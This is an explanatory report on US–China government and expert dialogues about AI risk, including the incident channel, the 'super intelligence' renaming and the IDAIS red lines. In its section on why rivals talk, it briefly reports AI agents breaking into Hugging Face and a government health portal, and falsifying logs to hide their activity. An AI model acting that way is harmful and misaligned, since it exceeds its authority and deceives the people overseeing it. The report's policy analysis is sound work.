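# US–China dialogue on long-term AI risk: norms for cooperation and crisis contacts

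## What US–China talks on AI risk are meant to do

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the technology as a strategic advantage. Since November 2023 they have talked on and off about its dangers, which range from the hacking of infrastructure to the use of AI to help build biological weapons. During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a standing AI Dialogue and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

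Diplomats classify such talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks involve only officials, Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outside experts, and Track 2 talks involve only non-officials, such as scientists, professors or retired generals, who speak for themselves. The AI Dialogue is Track 1. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is responsible for it on the US side. He leads on relations with China and met Vice Premier He Lifeng to create the dialogue, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

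### Three jobs

The talks have three separate purposes, and any one of them can succeed while the others fail. News reports tend to treat them as one. The full headline of *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, follows the vow with a "Nuclear-Hotline-Style" channel, as if a hotline were a form of cooperation on AI.

One purpose of the talks is to bring the two leaders' views of long-term risk closer together. If Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping disagree widely about how likely AI systems are to escape their developers' control in the next decade, and how bad that would be, they will want different things from every later negotiation. Their views can converge without a signed agreement, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this effort had succeeded. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told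 VOA, the US state-funded broadcaster, that this "risk conversation" was the low-hanging fruit.

Another aim is to set norms, which are shared expectations about proper conduct that states follow even where no treaty binds them. Some norms would cover cooperation, such as whether an American laboratory may share safety research with a Chinese one, and others would rule out certain uses of AI. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. Whether that becomes a norm depends on what the two militaries do afterwards. It also depends on verification, or how each side checks that the other is keeping its commitment, since a government could follow the rule in public and break it in a classified programme.

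The remaining job of the talks is to settle who calls whom in a crisis. A hotline is a standing, tested line between named offices. The incident channel did not meet that definition when the two governments announced it, since neither named the offices in its September text. Berkowitz (2026) also noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel. But a hotline does not require a shared view of the future, so two governments can want one even if they disagree about everything else.

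Diplomats also speak of confidence-building measures, which are steps such as giving notice or exchanging information that make it less likely that one side will misread the other. A hotline is one example. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the dialogue as a whole could be another.

### What Washington means by "super intelligence"

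American officials now call AI "super intelligence", or SI, and readers who don't know this will misread the September agreement. Researchers use "superintelligence" for something that does not yet exist, AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means the stage before that, AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, though definitions vary. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warned of this confusion when officials adopted the term.

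Trump announced the change on 22 September 2026, as Walker reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (2026), and a week later he ordered federal agencies to adopt it. Section 3 of his order, which appears in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "SI" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in US law. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that meaning: a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. A film recommender would qualify. Officials use the term just as broadly. On 13 November, with every flight in the country at a standstill, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be to blame. "We call it 'SI' around here," he replied, in the account that Hendrix (2026) gives in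 *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

The "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" are the same talks under two names, and neither government's text singles out superintelligence in the researchers' sense. According to the White House fact sheet, whose wording appears in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two leaders also agreed to use the American term. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

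The meaning could still change. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until late November 2026, to propose a new legal definition, although only Congress can change the statute, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains.

### Why rivals would talk at all

Some harms cross borders, including loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot promptly stop it. This can happen with systems short of superintelligence. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Australia, which was not part of an AI race, later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.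 A government that wants to protect its own hospitals has an interest in how carefully the other country's laboratories work, whatever it thinks of that country.

Accidents can also look like attacks. If AI agents from an American company accidentally got into the control systems of a Chinese power grid, engineers in Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers. They might also find falsified logs, since the agents at Hugging Face tried to hide their activity that way. Little in that evidence would distinguish an accident from a military operation, and a government might retaliate in the hours before it learned that nobody had ordered the intrusion. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, researcher Christopher LaRoche said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate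 attack was under way.

Chinese officials make a broader case for the talks. Xi named AI as an area for joint work when he met Trump in October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. In May 2026 Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two countries needed to work together to develop AI and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington is not offering joint development, so the two sides' aims overlap less than their shared use of the word "dialogue" suggests. Trump does not want to share the American lead, and the experts who spoke to VOA expected no talks on technological cooperation.

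### The racing problem in numbers

Another reason for talks, and the most debated, is to reduce the pressure on both sides to cut safety work. If each side fears that the other will get ahead, each has a motive to make such cuts, and both end up running risks that neither would have chosen alone.

A toy example with invented numbers makes the logic easier to check. Each country either races, skimping on safety to move faster, or restrains itself. If both make the same choice, they finish level and each gains 6. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other gains 2. Racing also risks a disaster that would hit both countries, whoever caused it. The chance of disaster is zero if neither races, 20% if one does, and 30% if both do. Each payoff below is a country's gain minus the chance of disaster times the loss that country would suffer from it.

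| United States | China | Payoffs (US, China) if a disaster costs each side 10 | Payoffs (US, China) if a disaster costs each side 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Races | Restrains | 8, 0 | 4, −4 |
| Restrains | Races | 0, 8 | −4, 4 |
| Races | Races | 3, 3 | −3, −3 |

If the harm from a disaster is set at 10, the United States does better by racing than by restraining itself, whether China restrains itself (8 against 6) or races (3 against 0). China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 3 each, although mutual restraint would give them 6 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Talk alone does little to solve it, because each side gains by breaking its promise. An agreement would need verification and some penalty for cheating.

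Now suppose a disaster subtracts 30 from the payoff. If China restrains itself, the United States prefers mutual restraint (6) to winning a dangerous race (4). If it expects China to race, it still races, because −3 is better than −4. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best to cooperate if confident enough that the other will too. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice for the United States if it thinks the chance of Chinese restraint is above one in three. Talks can plausibly change that estimate before any treaty exists.

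One game becomes the other at a cost of 20. Above 40, each side does best by holding back whatever the other does, so neither needs reassurance.

Nobody knows how much harm racing would do, so each leader acts on his own estimate, and a race is avoidable only if both are worried. Suppose Trump puts the harm at 10 and Xi puts it at 30. Trump races whatever Xi does, and Xi, expecting this, races too. This is the argument for working on the leaders' views of long-term risk as a separate task, before any bargaining over rules.

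The example leaves out that the two countries are not equally placed, that companies do most of the racing, and that "restraint" is a matter of degree that outsiders struggle to observe. The leaders' public statements also don't show which column they have in mind. Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026 that "Whoever wins SI wins," which sounds like the mild-disaster column. But *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a report for The Epoch Times, also quotes him as saying that both leaders want "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

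### The case against talking

One objection to talks is that they can slow the leader. If the United States is ahead, a pace that both sides accept would disadvantage it more than China. This is a strong objection to a mutual slowdown but a very weak one to a crisis phone line. Bessent, who is running the talks, also wants to keep the American lead. He told CNBC "We must stay ahead" and called American laboratories' progress the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He sees no conflict with the talks, because he thinks human involvement in military operations has nothing to do with competition. Events so far support him. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and the presidents still met three days later.

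Talks can also leak sensitive knowledge. Bessent expects the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. A good test of whether a model can help design a pathogen also reveals something about what such a model would have to do. Incident reports are riskier to share because they reveal what a country's systems can do and where its defences failed. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Too much protection is also a problem, because officials who fear leaks may report so little that the call is useless.

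The objection that talks could create false comfort is harder to answer. Suppose a friendly dialogue and a new hotline persuade both leaders that the loss from a disaster has fallen to 10, when it is still 30. Both then race, and each has a true expected payoff of −3. The talks would have made things worse by reassuring the leaders without reducing the harm a disaster would do. This risk grows if the public expects much more than the talks can deliver. McGuire thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can support, and Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

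### Timeline

- 15 November 2023: President Joe Biden and Xi, meeting at Woodside, California, agree to hold government talks on AI.
- 14 May 2024: Officials from the two countries hold the first of these talks, in Geneva.
- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, affirm that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 30 October 2025: Xi names AI as an area for joint work at his meeting with Trump in Busan, South Korea.
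- 13–15 May 2026: Trump makes a state visit to China, on the dates that Fudan University (2026) gives, and agrees with Xi to hold a government dialogue on AI.
- 19–20 September 2026: Bessent works on the incident channel in pre-summit meetings with Chinese officials.
- 23–25 September 2026: Xi visits the United States; the two governments set up the AI Dialogue and agree to create the incident channel.
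- 29 September 2026: Trump orders federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".
- By 11 November 2026: Bessent describes the aims of the AI Dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, where Xi calls for AI to stay under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).
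- 20 November 2026: Bessent says both presidents want humans involved in military decisions, and Trump announces "joint guardrails".

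## How the official talks are set up and what they have agreed

Apart from the presidents' own summits, American and Chinese officials have had two confirmed exchanges on AI in the three years since Biden and Xi agreed to start them. They met in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. A third meeting was due in November 2026, and *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue takes the stage"), from Taiwan's United Daily News, gave the date as 27 November. As of 4 December, there is no known public record that this meeting took place or that either government postponed it.

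### How a round works

An official round begins when the two presidents, usually at a summit, give their staffs a mandate to talk. Each government names a lead official, the two staffs settle an agenda, and the delegations meet. Each side then publishes its own summary of the meeting, called a readout. A round can fail at any of these steps, and most of them have failed at least once.

A mandate for talks lasts only as long as the leaders support it. The one under Biden led to one meeting, and Trump and Xi had to agree on a new mandate in 2026. Lead officials need the authority to answer for their government and a counterpart who does roughly the same job. But in Geneva, American technology specialists met with a Chinese diplomat responsible for relations with North America.

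Each government can protect itself by keeping subjects off the agenda, but the other side may then have little reason to attend. In New York, the American side excluded export controls on AI chips, the subject that Chinese officials had most consistently wanted to reopen.

A bad exchange is hard to detect from outside because officials can read out prepared positions, learn nothing and still describe the meeting warmly. Outsiders can learn almost nothing, for example, from the phrase "candid, in-depth and constructive", which the Chinese side used for September's New York talks and the Commerce Ministry used for farm talks in November, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

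Each government writes its own readout of the talks, which makes it harder to tell what they agreed. A point that appears in both readouts is probably an agreement, while a point in only one may be just that government's wish or interpretation.

### Geneva, a two-year gap and Beijing

At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed only that their governments should talk about AI. Officials from the two governments met six months later in Geneva. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no second round.

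Officials did not meet again for talks on AI for more than two years. In that time, the United States elected a new president and fought a trade war with China in 2025. Biden and Xi did agree in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, but they did so at a leaders' summit, not in the officials' talks.

Trump and Xi restarted the official talks in Beijing in May 2026. During the summit, Bessent announced that the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices for keeping criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful AI models. He was concerned because Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had recently exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that Bessent's department was working with the 11 largest banks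 to patch weaknesses in their software. This may help explain why a finance minister spoke for the United States on AI safety.

The protocol did not appear. Four months later, Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides had signed nothing on AI in May. The only lasting result was the agreement to hold a government dialogue.

Bessent's reasons for talking could affect how long the talks last. He told CNBC in May that the Chinese wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he doubted there would be any discussion if China led. He spoke of rolling out American best practices and values to the world. If that is the American case for the dialogue, it weakens as China catches up, when each side would have more to fear from the other's systems. Chinese officials are also unlikely to see their role as adopting American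 practices.

In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported a different reason from former American officials, who thought safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good reason for American officials to attend, but also for Chinese officials to say as little as possible.

### New York, 20 September 2026

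Reuters reported in early September that the two governments were planning a meeting on AI safety for the middle of the month, citing two people familiar with the preparations. It would be the first formal bilateral meeting on AI in Trump's second term, and Bessent would lead the American side, according to the summary in Chinese Press' *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026). Asked on 7 September whether the talks would happen and what China hoped for, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to ifeng's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026).

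The meeting was part of a round of trade talks. Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang on Sunday 20 September at the Manhattan headquarters of JPMorgan, which lent the space. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the fullest account. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a communication channel, well short of a treaty. Working-level teams continued the talks into Monday.

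According to a Nikkei report cited by Stanciuc, the American side had planned to go further by raising AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and by asking laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. It is unclear whether Bessent raised all of this at the talks. The reports name four officials, all of whom work on finance or trade, and identify no AI specialist on either side.

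The US and Chinese accounts of the day barely overlap. Bessent told reporters about his proposal. The Chinese readout, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. Both sides agreed to meet again on AI but did not set a date, place or format.

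Four days later, Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong gave the exchange a higher status, calling it the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, since the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva. By the ministry's description, the AI talks were a new branch of the trade talks, which were then in their eighth round.

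### The two September texts

Trump and Xi approved the idea within the week. The White House released a fact sheet late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own text on the 26th. The American wording on AI below comes from Berkowitz's reporting. The Chinese wording comes from the English version in Xinhua's news flash *Urgent* (2026) and from the Foreign Ministry's list of outcomes.

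| Point | White House fact sheet | Chinese government text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To meet on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
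| Name for the technology | Both leaders agree to use "super intelligence" | No agreement on a name |
| Which incidents count | No definition | No definition |
| Who runs the channel | No office named | No office named |

The texts match closely in substance, which is good evidence that officials had agreed the wording beforehand. The only real dispute is over what to call the technology, and the choice of name has no practical consequences yet. The American "by November" differs little from the Chinese "in November", though it would also have allowed an earlier meeting.

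More importantly, neither government committed to negotiate rules, share test results or report any particular event. "Exchange views" is about the least demanding task diplomats can give a dialogue, and the American text goes no further. The two governments did agree to create the channel, but they could easily delay it or set it up in name only.

Both texts also refer to the "next" meeting, which implies that New York counted as the first. On 8 October, however, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would hold its *first* meeting, and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the department in charge but did not name it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Her answer is consistent with the work having moved from her ministry, which had led the Chinese side in Geneva, to the officials who handle trade.

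Trump set his own limits on the day the Chinese text came out, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that, with a lead of at least a year, it did not want to open its work to China (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). This narrows what Bessent can offer. An accident alert is compatible with what Trump said, but detailed help with safety testing may not be.

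### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent told a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November that he expected an exchange on testing. He also said the dialogue should reduce shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. This agenda was wider than the one in September's texts. It also differed from his agenda in May, when he talked mainly about keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists.

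He said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences and would go on competing. At the same dinner, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called joint work on AI governance indispensable, according to etnet's *美財長：中美已就AI設立新對話機制，防範共同風險及避免誤解* (2026). Neither man said publicly which offices would respond to an alert.

Two days later Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chip company Nvidia, after reports of an affair with a woman who US intelligence believed was spying for China. In *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, MacCarthy (2026) predicted that US officials would tighten chip controls but that the safety dialogue would survive. He expected it to be part of the discussions just before the presidents met in Shenzhen. The tighter controls came on 16 November. Accounts of the summit do not mention a separate AI meeting beforehand.

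The two presidents discussed AI on 19 November. According to the Chinese account relayed by Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, according to the Chinese readout, both sides also pledged more cooperation on AI. The article adds that the US had not yet published its own account.

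Bessent announced an agreement on military decisions the day after the talks, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. His account may well be true, since Xi's public remarks about human control support it. However, a cabinet member's recollection on CNBC gives the two militaries nothing to implement, and Chinese officials can later describe the conversation differently without contradicting any document.

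### Was there a November round?

The evidence for a meeting on 27 November is thin. UDN is the only known source for the date, and its report contains a small slip. It said the two sides had agreed in September to meet again in the fourth quarter, whereas both official texts mention November. UDN reported that both governments had formally confirmed the date, that preparations were going ahead within the trade consultation mechanism, and that the two teams had discussed the agenda and participants online and in person. It named He and Bessent as the leads for September's round, but no one for the new one.

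The presidents' conversation in Shenzhen probably did not serve as the round. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("US–China AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), an opinion article from 24 November, still had a caption describing the next dialogue as set for November. A caption is weak evidence, but it is consistent with UDN's later date.

Officials might also have met on the 27th without announcing it, but a delay is more likely because the Chinese side has recently publicised talks quickly. It published a readout of the New York talks within a day, and on 25 November it announced farm talks that had ended the day before. Those farm talks were the first meeting of a working group under the two countries' new Board of Trade, which handles tariffs and market access. Officials had at least as much reason to publicise an AI meeting that both presidents had promised.

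Six days after the supposed meeting, Qiu Wenxing, a minister at the Chinese embassy in Washington, gave a speech on relations with the United States. He listed coordination on AI safety among the things the two countries should strengthen. UDN's report on the speech, *美國會就職前 陸駐美公使：將與兩黨議員接觸 說明「為何要友好相處」*, mentions no recent round of talks. None of this proves that the meeting was postponed, because a week is a short time in diplomacy and a readout could still appear.

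### Why Treasury and a vice premier run the talks

The two governments meet most often through the economic track. When they needed a forum for discussing AI, this track already had senior officials, regular meetings and staff who knew each other.

The main benefit of having senior officials lead the talks is their access to the presidents. Bessent made his proposal on a Sunday, and by Friday night the White House had announced a channel that both leaders had approved. Bessent also sat beside Trump in Shenzhen. The Geneva officials, who ranked well below a cabinet secretary or a vice premier, never held a second meeting. Rank does not fully explain the difference, because Trump and Xi had already decided in May that they wanted a dialogue. But an official who can get the president's answer to a proposal within days is valuable in any negotiation, and more so in a crisis.

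The drawback is that the same officials negotiate AI safety and the two countries' worst commercial disputes. In May, Bessent told CNBC that he knew nothing about a decision to let around ten Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and that the Commerce Department handled such matters. That separation had ended by November. Mint reported that Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule on Chinese access to chips, although the Commerce Department issued it. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

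It targets the rental of advanced American chips in data centres outside China, which matters a great deal to Chinese developers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. Moonshot AI, one of China's leading developers, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access completely. Its rival Z.AI may have to delay its next flagship model until 2027, people familiar with the company told Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

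Bessent's department has just made it harder for Chinese companies such as Moonshot to train models, which complicates the safety work. If Bessent asked He Lifeng for early warning when a Chinese company's model behaves dangerously, the warning would have to start with engineers at these companies. They could reasonably fear that admitting a problem would become an argument for the next restriction. Treasury has also imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, a charge China's Commerce Ministry says has no factual basis, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

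The trade deadline is a separate danger. The September summit extended the tariff truce by two months, from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, but relations have since worsened. In the last days of November, the Trump administration announced plans for 20% tariffs on Chinese goods and warned that they could double if trade talks failed. China placed export controls on certain advanced robots. Hours later, three American agencies, including Greer's, warned companies about the risks of doing business in China, The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reported. Both Americans who met He Lifeng in September lead agencies that have since taken measures against China.

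Beijing could respond by suspending the AI Dialogue, which wouldn't hurt its exporters. In July 2024 it similarly broke off nuclear arms control talks with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese negotiators could also offer to cooperate on safety in exchange for relief from chip controls. Greer excluded export controls from the New York talks to prevent that bargain, but the exclusion is hard to maintain when the same four people negotiate both subjects.

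So far the damage looks smaller than this might suggest. China's Commerce Ministry complained that the November chip rule broke the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its pause on restrictions on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, though it could have let the pause lapse. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told Bloomberg that China was showing patience while Washington decided what it wanted. The farm talks went ahead in the same week. So if the AI round did slip, the general trade quarrel does not fully explain it. The chip dispute may, because unlike farm trade it concerns AI.

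This exposure could decrease. MacCarthy argues that Chinese authorities no longer want to depend on American chips and would rather accept a period of weaker ones from domestic suppliers such as Huawei. The Straits Times reported that Bessent has spoken of a "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200, which is consistent with that argument. If China becomes self-sufficient in chips, there will be less for Washington to withhold or Beijing to demand. Moonshot's dependence on rented American chips suggests that this is still some years away.

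If the dialogue moved to diplomats or security officials, they could meet without the pressure of a tariff deadline and might bring more technical knowledge, but they would probably lose quick access to the presidents. A compromise would leave Bessent and He in charge of the mandate and give the alerts and testing exchanges to specialists who keep meeting when trade talks go badly. Neither government has announced such an arrangement.

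### Near the limit, or just starting?

Events since September mostly fit McGuire's view that September's results may be close to the limit of what relations allow. The two governments are not known to have made any new written commitment on AI with operational detail, and Trump has ruled out opening American work to China. Compromise may also become harder in January, when a new Congress takes office. Democrats intend to press for stricter chip controls, according to an International Crisis Group analyst quoted by The Straits Times.

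Wang Zichen, of the Beijing-based Center for China and Globalization, puts more weight on the contact itself. He told CBS News that the attention to working-level engagement and crisis management looked like an effort to make stability more durable. On this view, a limited agreement is a reasonable start. Even without signing anything, officials who meet regularly learn who has authority on the other side, which questions get real answers and how their counterparts describe a problem, which would be useful in the first hour of an emergency.

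The Board of Trade gives some idea of how quickly such contact leads to working bodies. Trump and Xi agreed to create it in mid-May 2026, it began operating in late September, and its agriculture group first met on 23 November, about six months after the agreement. At the same pace, the AI Dialogue would hold its first working-group meeting around the end of March 2027, so a missed date in November would be a bad sign but not a decisive one. This timeline is somewhat optimistic for AI because trade negotiators have concessions to exchange. They are working on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of each side's goods, and no similar exchange is available on AI while chips are excluded from negotiation.

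McGuire is probably right about new commitments, at least until the trade truce is settled. Wang could still be right too, because regular contact could be worth having even if the two governments never add to the September text. But his argument depends on the meetings taking place, and New York is the only confirmed one between officials since Trump returned to office. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. They could use it to name the offices that will run the channel and set a date for the next round, neither of which requires Washington to share any technology.

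## What unofficial dialogues between experts do

American and Chinese experts were already talking about AI in 2019, four years before their governments agreed to do so. One series, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The experts cannot commit their governments to anything, but they can try out ideas that officials would hesitate to raise and write texts that officials may borrow from later. Participants believe that governments have borrowed from these texts, but the documents offer only limited evidence of it.

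### How Brookings and Tsinghua run their talks

The fullest public account of the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy is Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a webinar with members of both teams. In it, Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, recalled that Brookings approached the centre's chair, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, at a forum in July 2019. The first round took place that October.

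The Berggruen Institute, a private think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest funded the dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Each side brings its own team, and the members change little. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden, has led the Americans. Xiao draws on a pool of 20 to 30 Chinese experts, who cannot all attend every round but contribute in other ways. The Chinese group also holds its own meetings.

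The teams met in neutral countries, or online during the pandemic, and published nothing for the first few years. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, thinks this privacy reduced the pressure on them, and he also gives the dinners a good deal of credit.

Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole considers these among the most useful things they did, because people in both countries were arguing that caution was pointless when the other side did not understand the dangers and would rush ahead anyway. That argument is harder to defend when a memo from the other side describes the same dangers. In the racing example from the first section, such memos make each side think the other is more likely to hold back. But they affect only the people who read them, and those people don't decide how fast either country builds.

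The teams also played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon sets off an unintended escalation, and left open which country's weapon it was. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider learned a lot about what the other side feared from the scenarios it chose.

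Most of the public output is a pair of glossaries. The experts had found that they used the same words for different things, and decided that each team would write its own definitions. A joint definition might have hidden the disagreement behind vague wording. The American half, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), came out in August 2024. At a round in Munich, the teams proposed 20 terms about risk and defined nine of them, as Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records. Those nine terms came out in March 2025, and Brookings added another in January 2026.

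The American glossary defines "loss of control" as humans being unable to direct or oversee an AI system. That would be a reasonable starting point for officials who have to decide what to report. The definition of "catastrophic risk" would help them much less, because it requires permanent harm to at least a fifth of a nation's population, or the immediate loss of half its infrastructure or livable environment. In the United States, a fifth is nearly 70 million people, so the break-in at Hugging Face would fall far short. The glossary does not present any of these definitions as official.

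### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

A second series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), brings together scientists from many countries and publishes a signed statement after every meeting. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, convened the first meeting with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The research non-profit FAR.AI organised it (*Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, 2023). The Safe AI Forum has run the series since then, at first as a FAR.AI project and now as an independent non-profit (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, 2025).

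The details below come from IDAIS's own page, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, and, for London, from Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

| Meeting | Partners | What the signatories called for |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Coordinated work on safety research and governance |
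| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Five red lines for AI development |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Emergency preparedness, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Mandatory safety testing, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start |
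| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

On the first day in Beijing, the scientists held discussions and agreed on a statement. On the second, they took it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, which brought the Track 2 meeting close to Track 1.5. The list of signatories also mixed official and unofficial participants, since the 24 names included British government officials, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China.

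IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), signed in Beijing, sets five limits on AI systems. No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. None should act to gain undue power or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. None should be able to independently carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm. The fifth limit protects the other four by requiring that no system be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross them.

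They also proposed a way to enforce the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size, developers would have to show that their systems could not cross a line, and countries would have to pass an international audit of their rules to keep access to global markets. Developers and public funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The signatories included heads of Chinese AI companies, among them Zhang Peng of Zhipu (now Z.AI).

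Several of the red lines are very strict because they concern what a system is *able* to do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Two years later, the scientists in London judged that frontier AI could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, which comes close to the Beijing line on cyberattacks. The line had not stopped developers from building such systems, and the scientists now sought to limit the damage rather than ban the systems. They wanted governments and developers to test models before release, delay wider access where necessary, check users' identities and let defenders patch their software first.

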